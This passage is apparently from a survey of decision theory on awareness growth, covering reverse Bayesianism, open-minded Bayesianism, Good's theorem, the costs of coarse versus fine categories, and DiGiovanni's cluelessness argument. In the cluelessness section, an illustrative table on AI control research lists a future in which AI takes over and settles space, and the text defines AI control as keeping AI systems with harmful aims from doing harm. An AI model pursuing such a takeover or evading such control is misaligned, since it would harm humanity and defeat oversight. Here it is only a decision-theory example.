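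The rule does even worse if it applies to all these propositions at once, because Bob and "a tenant" must then remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for another tenant. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested limiting the rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is irrelevant, in a sense they define formally. Mahtani shows that this version handles the flat example well but requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion get 0.4 each, so a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing tails.

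Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the guest learns that another tenant is singing. On a first visit to what looks like communal housing, the guest would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. The difference must come from something already in their minds, although neither had thought of another tenant. If these attitudes are credences, and some new evidence brings the possibility to mind, ordinary conditioning can explain the change. This account works well for the guest but poorly for someone who lacks the necessary concepts, and Mahtani doesn't try to extend it to radically new ideas.

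Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from the same cases. Roussos divides awareness growth into two parts, a change in the possibilities and an extension of beliefs to the new ones, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism.

### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

So far the question has been how credences should change. A person's list of outcomes can change too, and with it the utilities. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, extends Savage's framework to cover both. In Dietrich's model, a person has a different set of states and outcomes in each *context*, and each set may be coarse, incomplete or both. Dietrich adapts Savage's postulates into six axioms and proves that a person's preferences satisfy them if and only if the person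 maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules when the context changes:

1. The utilities of outcomes that remain on the list change only in scale, meaning that the person may multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant.
2. The probabilities of events made up of states that remain on the list all change by the same factor.
3. Enough events have probabilities that never change, however the person conceives of the world.

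The person's preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to a choice of scale. With only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

The second rule is a form of reverse Bayesianism, and it depends on a stronger version of the sure-thing principle. For example, one bet might pay a prize if the film is French and another the same prize if it is German, with neither paying if the film is a drama. Dietrich's axiom requires that the choice between the bets not depend on whether the person has thought of dramas, since both bets have the same result if the film is a drama. This preserves the ranking of the old events by probability, and the other axioms help ensure that the ratios of their probabilities also stay the same.

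The third rule replaces Savage's demand that people distinguish infinitely many states. Sequences of fair coin tosses are the standard example. Ten tosses divide the possibilities into 1,024 events, each with a probability below one in a thousand, and more tosses divide them further. Dietrich's theory requires only that people could add the tosses to their list of possibilities without changing their other preferences, so they don't have to keep all these events in mind at once.

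Utilities may need real revision, not just a change of scale. Suppose a diner considers soup, pasta and fish on Monday, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. On Tuesday the diner considers pasta, fish and steak, and prefers steak to fish by as much as fish to pasta, so steak gets 3 on Monday's scale. On Wednesday the diner considers soup, fish and steak, and the gap between soup and fish is five times the gap between fish and steak, which puts soup at −3 on Monday's scale instead of 0. No single scale fits all three days, yet the diner obeys the first rule throughout. Any two days share only two dishes, and two utilities can always be rescaled to match two others in the same order.

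The second rule doesn't apply to a state that has been split. In Dietrich's example, someone may find "war" likely when thinking of it as a single possibility, but unlikely after dividing it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, since each seems implausible. The theorem allows this. It also allows the woman at the cinema to become more confident of a thriller, because every state on her original list has been split. For the coin, the result depends on whether her original state "tails" already included coins with Stonehenge on them. If it did, only "heads" remains unsplit, and the second rule allows it any probability. If it didn't, the rule keeps heads and the lion equally probable. The rule by itself doesn't require a probability of 50% for heads in either case.

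### Open-minded Bayesians

Scientists encounter new hypotheses during an investigation, when they already have data. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose an *open-minded Bayesianism* to handle this. Whenever someone formulates a new hypothesis, the reasoner divides the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all.

They offer several versions. The "vocal" reasoner writes symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood and keeps them in every calculation, like the x in the doctor's formula. The "silent" reasoner avoids the symbols and reports only probabilities conditional on the hypotheses listed so far. A silent doctor would say that malaria is 86% probable if the patient has malaria or typhoid. When a new hypothesis appears, the silent reasoner may give it any posterior. The "hybrid" reasoner is also silent most of the time, but when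 a new hypothesis appears, takes its prior out of the catch-all's and calculates its posterior from the old data.

Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether open-minded reasoners keep the ordinary Bayesian guarantee of accurate forecasts in the long run once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They do if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, since the reasoner then has a fixed list. If false hypotheses can keep arriving forever, none of the versions of open-minded Bayesianism keeps this guarantee.

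The silent version can fail even when the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose a coin is fair and the list includes "fair". Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis under which the next flip is certain to land heads, and each time the reasoner gives it a posterior of 60%. The forecast for heads is at least 60% whenever this happens, so it never settles at 50%.

The hybrid version does not prevent this, even though its catch-all has limited credence, because people can tailor new hypotheses to old data. After 20 flips, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the exact sequence observed a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis written to match the record gives it a probability of 1. If "fair" was the only hypothesis on the list, a tailored hypothesis with a prior of one in a million then gets a posterior of 51%. After 40 flips, a prior of one in a trillion is enough for about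 the same posterior. The prior needed shrinks so quickly with more flips that even a small catch-all can supply the priors for an endless series of such hypotheses.

Sterkenburg and De Heide therefore propose a "forward-looking" version. A new hypothesis gets its prior from the catch-all, whose own prior must have a definite value, and is treated as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the reasoner did. A prior of one in a million then gives a posterior of one in a million. If the catch-all started with 10%, the priors of all the new hypotheses together can never exceed 10%, and the true hypothesis keeps the prior it received when it was added. The dominance argument for ordinary Bayesian mixtures then applies again, and the forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

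The drawback of this forward-looking approach is that a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting old data. If the doctor thinks of dengue because it would explain the patient's symptoms, those symptoms don't count in its favour, and only later tests can. Some philosophers welcome this because the symptoms already prompted the idea, and using them as evidence for it would count them twice. But a theory that explains a long-standing puzzle does seem to deserve some credit for it, and a forward-looking reasoner can give that credit only informally, by assigning the theory a larger prior.

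### A rule or a new prior

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew tests whether the standard arguments for conditioning can be extended to awareness growth. These arguments all support the same rule for updating on evidence, but they lead to different conclusions about awareness growth.

One argument for planning to condition is that this plan has the highest expected utility. To calculate the expected utility of a plan for awareness growth, people would need credences about which new ideas they will have, but they can't consider a specific new idea without already having it. Pettigrew concludes that this argument therefore permits any change in credences when awareness grows. Extending the old credences to cover possible new ideas would supply the missing credences, but it would assume that the old credences are the right starting point, which the argument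 was supposed to establish.

Another argument, based on bets, leads to a condition like Huttegger's, that current credences must be an average of the possible later ones. This condition also rules out very little. Suppose a man is 50% confident that his friend Jan is on the political left. He plans to lower this to 5/12 if he discovers a distinction between kinds of left-wing politics, and to raise it to 7/12 if he discovers one between kinds of right-wing politics. The plan seems arbitrary, but it meets the condition because the two numbers average 50%.

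A third possible norm is to leave every old credence unchanged. Pettigrew finds this much too strict. It would also leave no credence for dengue in the doctor's case, since the credences in malaria and typhoid already add up to 1.

Pettigrew gives an example in which starting afresh looks reasonable. Someone with no relevant information gives equal credence to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and "ordoliberals", and give each of the four positions 1/4, as they would have done had they known of all four from the start. Their credence that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The example becomes less persuasive if we divide liberals into ten kinds, because that credence would then rise to 10/12 even though the person has learned nothing about Jan or about how common liberals are.

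Some Bayesians would accept a fresh start in every case because they believe a person's total evidence always determines one correct set of credences, whatever the old ones were. Pettigrew doesn't go that far, but holds that awareness growth constrains credences much less than evidence does. Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar view for a different reason. They think a new idea can change how a person understands any of the old propositions, which leaves no clear set of credences to preserve.

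Romanovskiy agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but thinks it can still serve as part of a general procedure. The doctor would keep the ratio between the probabilities of malaria and typhoid unless learning about dengue gave a reason to change it. Economists have also loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who has several priors, with different degrees of confidence in each, and acts on the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she updates all of them by reverse Bayesianism, along with her confidence in them, and may end up trusting a different one most. She would then appear to have abandoned her old beliefs for a new prior, even though she had followed the rule throughout.

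## How fine a finite reasoner's hypotheses should be

A doctor who has learned to tell dengue from malaria could also learn to distinguish strains of malaria, or patients of different ages. An ideal Bayesian has no reason to avoid these finer distinctions. But a finite reasoner needs data to estimate each new probability and time to work out its implications, and may use the finer categories badly.

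### Free information never hurts an ideal Bayesian

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an ideal Bayesian's decisions worse on average. Savage's omelet example illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the cook can hold the sixth egg up to a light before deciding what to do with it. A good egg passes this test 90% of the time and a rotten one 10%.

| Act | Egg passes | Egg fails | Total |
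|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 7.20 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 6.62 | 1.98 | 8.6 |
| Throw it away | 5.20 | 2.00 | 7.2 |

Each entry is the part of an act's expected utility that comes from that test result. For example, the egg has a 72% chance of being good and passing, and a 2% chance of being rotten and passing, so the saucer's first entry is 0.72 × 9 + 0.02 × 7 = 6.62.

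Without the test, the cook has to choose a single row, and the best row total is 8.6. The test lets the cook choose the best entry in each column, for a total of 7.20 + 2.00 = 9.2. This total can't be lower than the best row total, because the best entry in a column is at least as large as any other entry in it. The two are equal only if some act is best whatever the result. A more detailed test would split the columns further, which can't lower the total either, for the same reason.

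Good wanted to explain why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence, a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes several earlier versions of the argument. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage gave his own proof in 1954. Savage thought the result almost obvious, since "the person is free to ignore the observation".

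The result depends on its assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, lists three of these assumptions: people must be certain they will maximise expected utility after the observation, their preferences must not change, and they must update by conditioning.

Making the observation must also leave the chances of the states unchanged, and this condition often fails when other people are involved. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two equally probable states they are in. Each has one best choice, and both receive 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the second player always has a more tempting option than the original one. The first player anticipates this and switches to a safer choice,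 so the second player ends up with at most 1.5 and would have been better off refusing the information.

The theorem also requires a single prior. The commuter who judged bets by their worst expected payoff had a reason not to look out of the window, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories. When all the assumptions hold, a finer distinction can hurt only if drawing it uses resources.

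### The cost in data

Suppose the commuter wants to learn from past records how the chance of a late train depends on temperature. She divides the temperature range into k equal cells. Her forecast for each cell is the fraction of past days in that cell when the train was late.

Her forecasts have two sources of error. Lumping days together ignores differences within a cell. Halving the width of the cells roughly halves those differences, so the squared error from lumping is proportional to 1/k². But if she has n days of records, each cell contains only about n/k of them. The squared error of a frequency estimated from n/k days is proportional to k/n. Leaving out the constants, her total error is

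1/k² + k/n

This is lowest when 2/k³ = 1/n, so the best number of cells is (2n)^(1/3). With 1,000 days of records, that is about 13:

| Cells | Error from lumping | Error from estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| 13 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With a million days, the best number of cells is 126, so a thousand times as much data justifies only about ten times as many cells, though it reduces the total error a hundredfold. The exact numbers depend on the constants. If the chance of a late train rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the range, the two errors are about 1/(12k²) and k/(6n), and the best number of cells is n^(1/3), which is 10 for a thousand days and 100 for a million.

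The problem gets much worse with more features. If the commuter divides each of ten features, such as temperature, wind and the number of passengers, into m intervals, she has m¹⁰ cells and a total error of about 1/m² + m¹⁰/n. Even with a million days of records, her error is smallest with only three intervals per feature. It is then 0.17, about 900 times as large as with temperature alone.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the commuter isn't using a prior. She estimates each cell separately, as if lateness on 10-degree days were unrelated to lateness on 11-degree days. A Bayesian who expects similar temperatures to have similar effects could use a thousand narrow cells and draw on the records from each when forecasting for its neighbours. But this requires more calculation and a reasonable prior for how quickly the chance of a late train changes with temperature.

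Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, study people who choose coarse decision rules, which ignore fine differences in their information, even though they could use finer ones. These people draw conclusions with classical statistical methods instead of a prior. Coarse rules protect them from *overfitting*, or mistaking accidents in past data for lasting patterns. In this theory, how coarse the rules should be depends mainly on the amount of data.

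Al-Najjar and Pai also find that people may choose a coarser rule when the stakes are higher. This may be because they want more reliable estimates, which require more observations in each cell.

### The cost in computation

A reasoner with unlimited data would still have to store and use all these distinctions. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed to study how far a message can be compressed, offers a simple way to include this cost. The reasoner chooses a way of responding to the state of the world that minimises

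expected loss + c × I

Here c is the penalty per bit of information, and I is the *mutual information* between the state and the act, which measures in bits how closely the act depends on the state.

Suppose rain and dry weather are equally probable, and dressing for the wrong one carries a penalty of 1. If each bit of information about the weather adds a penalty of 0.5, finding out the weather exactly gives a total penalty of 0.5, and so does guessing, on average. Dressing correctly 80% of the time requires only 0.28 bits, which lowers the average total to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.34. If each bit adds a penalty of c, the best error rate is 1/(1 + 2^(1/c)), which is about 0.1% when c is 0.1 and 41% when c is 2.

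Counting bits also shows why further refinement eventually stops being worthwhile. Distinguishing k equally probable cells takes log₂ k bits, so the commuter needs one more bit each time she doubles the number of cells. That extra bit lowers her lumping error by 0.19 when she goes from two cells to four, but by only 0.012 when she goes from eight to sixteen.

The best categories depend on the decision. If two strains of malaria need the same treatment, a doctor choosing a treatment gains nothing by telling them apart, but does need the patient's weight to set the dose. A researcher tracing the source of an outbreak might need to know the strain but not the weight.

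The penalty per bit is only a rough measure of how much computation a model needs. As with the Bayesian networks described earlier, a model with many variables can be easier to use than a smaller one. Finding the best categories also requires the probability of every state and the loss from every act, which a finite reasoner may not be able to work out.

A reasoner can instead decide step by step whether to keep thinking. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) explores the idea that people judge probabilities by drawing samples, and analyses choices about how to reason in terms of the value of information. Suppose someone can win $1 by guessing whether it will rain, and the chance of rain is 70%. They can imagine how the day might go, and each imagined day also has a 70% chance of rain. If they guess whatever happens on one imagined day, they win 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following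 the majority of three imagined days raises this to 61%, and an unlimited number would raise it to 70%. The two extra samples add about 3.4 cents to the expected winnings, so they aren't worth drawing if each one takes two cents' worth of effort.

But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and deciding whether to work that out takes more. Icard discusses this regress. A designer, or a person with long experience of similar problems, can stop it by settling on a policy in advance.

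### Simplified models in human planning

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify problems in line with this kind of trade-off. Participants moved a marker through grid mazes and could see all the obstacles from the start. They then rated on a nine-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle.

Ho and colleagues compared these ratings with a model that chooses among simplified maps. A map can include or omit each obstacle, so a maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible maps. The model scores a map by how well the plan based on it works in the real maze, minus a penalty for each obstacle on the map. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model tended to include. Further experiments that tested people's memory of the obstacles gave similar results.

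The findings suggest that people leave out details that don't affect their plans, but they don't show how people identify those details. Scoring all 128 maps would take more work than planning with the full maze, so people must use some shortcut.

Lionel Wong, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) studied how people find the relevant considerations in unfamiliar situations where, unlike in a maze, not everything that might matter is in view. They asked people to predict the results of sports contests from short descriptions, some of which added details that no fixed model would have included. They compared these predictions with those of a program that builds a small probabilistic model for each description. The program uses a language model to retrieve relevant background knowledge and write the small model, then makes predictions by ordinary probabilistic inference. It matched people's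 judgments better than the language model did alone, even when the language model reasoned step by step. The result is consistent with people building small models on demand, though other processes could produce similar judgments.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let seventy people choose how finely to observe while trying to discover how the properties of some flasks, such as temperature and weight, affected one another. At each step, people changed one property and chose a scale with two, four or eight levels for seeing the effects. Finer scales distinguished more values but were noisier. At the end of each task, people had to bring particular properties to target values.

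People chose the four-level scale for 43% of their observations, the eight-level scale for 38% and the two-level scale for 19%. Between the first task and the last, use of the four-level scale rose from 35% to 46%, while that of the two-level scale fell from 25% to 17%. People who used the four-level scale more also tended to reach more of their goals, but the correlation was modest (0.24) and the scale may not have caused the success. When people used it more than they usually did, the improvement was too uncertain to count as evidence of an effect.

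Dai and colleagues propose that people choose a scale by *representational empowerment*, which measures how much changing their model could expand the goals they can reach. This rule predicted people's choices of scale better than the alternative rules in the main analysis, but its average advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers varied their assumptions about how people update beliefs. Habit had a much stronger influence, since people kept the same scale on 67% of consecutive steps.

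### Judgments that depend on the list of cases

People's probabilities also depend on how someone else has divided up the possibilities. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named categories, such as a flat battery and a defective ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. People assigned 7.8% of failures to the seventh.

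Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. In a further experiment, splitting a branch in two increased the total probability people assigned to it.

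Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994 when they asked students why a randomly chosen person had died. On average, the students gave natural causes a probability of 58%. When Tversky and Koehler asked about separate natural causes, the average answers were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Probability theory doesn't allow this, because the probability of a coarse hypothesis is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Tversky and Koehler's *support theory* assigns a number s to each description of an event instead of to the event itself. The judged probability of A rather than B is

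s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of a hypothesis can increase its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases seem more important. Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has a support of 4, so natural causes get a probability of 60%. Replacing "natural causes" with a list of diseases that covers the same deaths but has a total support of 9 raises the probability to 9/13, or 69%.

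Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) offered a further explanation, that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. Each category would start at about 14% if there were seven and 25% if there were four. Someone who wants a hazard to look important can therefore list it as several separate hazards.

These experiments don't establish which list produces the most accurate judgments. A short list leads people to neglect what is missing, but a long one can lead them to give too much weight to whatever has the most entries. An analyst could ask for the same probability using several lists. If the answers differ, at least some of the difference comes from the lists rather than from knowledge of the subject.

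### Finer categories used badly

In *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (2025), the economist Alexander Jakobsen models people who divide the possible probability distributions into categories, each with one representative belief. After seeing evidence, a person finds the category that contains the correct Bayesian posterior and adopts its representative belief. For example, someone might treat any probability between 30% and 70% as 50%, anything higher as 90% and anything lower as 10%.

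Jakobsen proves that this model is equivalent to three conditions, all of which Bayes' rule satisfies:

1. Only the ratios between the likelihoods of the evidence affect the person's belief.
2. If either of two signals would lead to the same belief, then learning only that one of them occurred also leads to that belief.
3. If the evidence exactly supports one of the beliefs that the person ever adopts, the person adopts it.

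The model can produce several errors that psychologists have observed, including reacting too little or too much to evidence. In the example, someone who starts at 50% and should move to 65% doesn't move at all, while someone who should move to 75% jumps to 90%. Because the model allows such different errors, it is hard to test by looking for only one kind. But it does predict that when someone reacts wrongly to a piece of evidence, slightly different evidence would usually leave them with exactly the same belief.

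Rounding causes larger errors when people do it repeatedly. Suppose someone starts at 50% and sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring a hypothesis by 2 to 1. The correct posterior is 99.9%. But if they round after each piece, they move to 67% and return to 50% every time, so they learn nothing. Repeated rounding can also make the order of the evidence matter. Two pieces that favour opposite sides by 3 to 1 should cancel out. Someone who sees the favourable one first goes to 75%, rounds up to 90%, falls back to 75% and rounds up to 90% again. If they see the unfavourable one first, they end at 10%. People can avoid both errors by keeping all the evidence and rounding only at the end.

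Finer categories can also make decisions worse. In an example adapted from Jakobsen, two people are each 80% confident that it will rain, and each wins $1 for a correct guess. They then see a free signal that has a 40% chance of making rain certain and a 60% chance of lowering the correct probability of rain to 67%.

The first person uses only the categories "rain is impossible" and "rain is possible", and uses 80% for the second. This person always guesses rain and wins 80% of the time. The second person divides "rain is possible" at 75%, and uses 80% above that and 33% below it. When the correct probability is 67%, this person adopts 33%, guesses that it will stay dry, and is right only a third of the time. Overall, they win 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. They would have won 80% of the time without the signal, so the free information made them worse off.

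Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the second person's beliefs aren't the correct posteriors. Jakobsen proves that, under mild conditions, refining the categories is guaranteed not to harm any decision only if the person adopts each new belief exactly when it is the correct posterior. A refinement that only replaces one crude approximation with two smaller ones therefore carries some risk, though it may still help in the decisions the person usually faces.

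### What artificial agents must represent

Some AI researchers have hoped to build capable agents that respond directly to what they observe, without learning a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this approach in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in one state leads to another state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences.

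Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can work out every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might choose between making an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts and making it succeed more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues whichever goal is easier. Repeating the choice with different thresholds shows where the agent switches goals, which reveals roughly how often the action succeeds.

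If δ is 0.1 and P is 50%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps, and 0.75 points for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it is competent over long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned anything useful about such events.

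Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can achieve every goal it must reach with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so the need for a model comes from long-term goals. In a test with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals at which the agents were competent.

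The theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in its model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also takes the list of states as given. If two strains of malaria count as one state on that list, the agent doesn't have to distinguish them. An agent with only a few goals may need much less information. Ho's participants, for example, could ignore obstacles that didn't affect their route.

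Dai and colleagues tested whether an artificial agent could choose its own level of detail. They simulated the flask experiment with randomly generated networks of ten variables and let agents make 1,000 changes per task. They scored the agents' conclusions by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the agents found.

When the four-level scale was the most reliable, agents that chose their scale by representational empowerment scored 0.70 on new tasks, compared with 0.38 for agents that chose it at random. But agents that always used the four-level scale and picked their experiments at random scored 0.71, so choosing by representational empowerment had no clear advantage over a good fixed scale.

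The rule failed when the coarsest scale was best for recovering the network. Agents that always used two levels scored 0.52, compared with 0.19 for those that always used eight. Agents following the rule chose eight levels for 91% of their observations and scored only 0.14. The rule rewards the ability to reach many different goals, and eight levels allow more precise goals than two. With 1,000 observations, the agents could also expect to average out much of the noise.

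Dai and colleagues then made the four-level scale noisier and cut the number of observations to 20. The agents chose the coarsest scale 59% of the time, but their score was 0.18, compared with 0.33 with all 1,000 observations at the same noise level. Dai and colleagues count the original failure as a negative result and don't regard these later tests as evidence that the rule reliably finds the coarse scale when it is best.

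## Whether coarse hypotheses can guide choices about the far future

How much detail a reasoner needs depends on what is at stake. For an *impartial altruist*, who cares about everyone's welfare however distant they are in space or time, that is the entire history of the world. Two futures that both fit "humans settle other planets" could differ enormously in how many people live and how well. In a 2025 essay series, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that our hypotheses about the future are too coarse to justify an impartial altruist in choosing one action over another.

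People conceive of possible futures only in broad categories, and some possible futures don't fit any category they have thought of. DiGiovanni calls this problem *unawareness*. Rules for awareness growth, such as reverse Bayesianism, apply once a new possibility has come to mind, but an altruist has to choose before then.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

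1. Impartial altruists are justified in preferring an action only if they expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value than the alternative.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting either action to come out ahead, or for expecting a tie.
3. Our understanding of any action's consequences over the whole future is that coarse.

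If all three are true, concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one action to another. People can still act on other values, such as honesty, compassion and loyalty to friends.

### Imprecise expected value

Suppose an action moves 0.1 of probability from one future to another. The first future is worth between 0 and 10, and the second between −10 and 30. At worst, the action changes expected value by 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = −2. At best, it changes it by 0.1 × (30 − 0) = 3. The description therefore doesn't determine whether the action's effect is good or bad.

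DiGiovanni's *unawareness-inclusive expected value* generalizes this. For each hypothesis, including the catch-all, the altruist lists some more specific versions and assigns each a value. Because no single set of probabilities for these versions seems justified, the altruist uses a credal set and calculates the expected value under every distribution in it. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution.

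The comparison has to be made one distribution at a time. If the second future in the illustration were always worth exactly 5 more than the first, the action would gain 0.5 however much the first was worth. Comparing the two ranges separately would miss this constant gain.

An undetermined comparison is also different from a tie. If acting and not acting were exactly equal in value, a bonus of 0.1 would make acting better. In the illustration, the same bonus only shifts the range to between −1.9 and 3.1, which leaves the comparison undetermined.

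DiGiovanni gives an example about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful aims. The values and changes in probability are guesses:

| Future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and settles space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
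| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

Changing one value reverses the verdict. DiGiovanni considers both values reasonable, since even well-meaning humans might reflect poorly on their values or cooperate badly.

Under the *maximality rule*, people may choose any option unless another is better under every distribution. The maximin rule would usually select a single option, but DiGiovanni rejects attempts to turn the range into a single number. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, had already argued that the maximality rule conflicts with many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. On his account, the conflict arises because our actions' indirect effects are overwhelmingly important and hard to discern.

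### Why a bet on a die is different

A rolled die can come to rest in an enormous number of positions, but a gambler distinguishes only six outcomes. This does no harm if a bet pays $6 for a six, because it pays the same in every position with the six on top. If the probability of a six is 1/6, the bet is worth $1, however that probability is divided among the positions.

Now suppose the bet pays a dollar for every centimetre between the die and the edge of the table. Rolling a six no longer determines the payout, so the gambler needs to know how probable each resting place is. An impartial altruist is in the same position, because the amount of welfare varies within every category of futures that anyone can describe.

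DiGiovanni thinks everyday decisions are usually safe for two further reasons: people understand the mechanisms involved, and they have succeeded at similar tasks before. Someone eating a sandwich can be confident that no overlooked mechanism will make it deadly. People have neither advantage when they try to influence the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine medieval altruists who might have tried to improve the distant future by forcibly spreading Christianity, without considering the benefits of science.

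### Non-realizability and complex cluelessness

Unawareness differs from a failure of realizability. The reasoner who considered only a 50% and an 80% chance of heads had no true hypothesis but knew exactly what each one predicted. "AI takes over" and "AI doesn't take over" cover every possibility, so one of them must be true, but neither has a definite value. DiGiovanni also points out that realizability can fail because a reasoner can't fully model itself, whereas many possibilities people overlook don't involve self-reference.

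Greaves's *complex cluelessness* is a broader problem. It arises when people have some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable consequences would be better, other reasons to think another's would be, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Unawareness is one cause, but people might also be unable to weigh conflicting evidence about outcomes they can describe. And someone might accept that unawareness is a problem for standard Bayesian theory without thinking it leads to complex cluelessness.

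Greaves contrasts this with simple cluelessness, where we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour one action over the other. Saving a child might save a future tyrant, but it is just as likely to save someone who would have stopped one.

### Is a best guess good enough?

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a competition in 2026 for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only modest evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

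Many critics attack the second premise. Greaves and MacAskill treat an overlooked distinction as ordinary missing information, which people handle by averaging over what they don't know. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary averaging starts with outcomes that each have a value. For a category such as "AI takes over", the average depends on an additional model of what the category contains, and we have no reason to choose one model over many others.

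A guess that is only slightly better than chance might still be useful. If a right choice gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10, someone who is right 51% of the time gains 0.2 per choice on average. The best political forecasters do better than chance without tracing every way that events could unfold, so perhaps altruists can too.

DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that success in such fields doesn't settle how precise people's credences should be, especially in unfamiliar domains. Intuitions about total welfare might track something other than truth, such as which hypotheses people find interesting. If the accuracy of these intuitions could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, the average gain is between −1 and 2, so its sign is again undetermined. Critics can fairly ask why the range should include figures below 50%. One reason is that people's whole way of thinking about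 the future could lead them in the wrong direction, as it could have for the medieval altruists.

Another reply is that the unforeseen effects cancel out. In *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, a question posted on behalf of the AI model Claude included an example from Joyce. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability x, there is another that lands grey with probability 1 − x. Joyce holds that a person drawing a coin should be exactly 50% confident that it will land grey, because the possibilities are symmetrical.

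DiGiovanni accepts this for the urn but not for the catch-all. Discovering one way an action could backfire should change what people expect from undiscovered possibilities, and people may be more likely to notice some kinds of possibility than others. A commenter on *Cluelessness* objected that anyone who knows the direction of such a bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions, and that an ambiguous update is different from no update.

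But even if there is reason to expect some asymmetry, it may be small. If an action's known effects are worth 1 and its unforeseen effects are worth between −0.5 and 0.5, the action is still better than doing nothing. The argument therefore depends on how wide the range should be. DiGiovanni admits to having no complete standard for which distributions to include, and suggests including all those that it would seem arbitrary to choose between.

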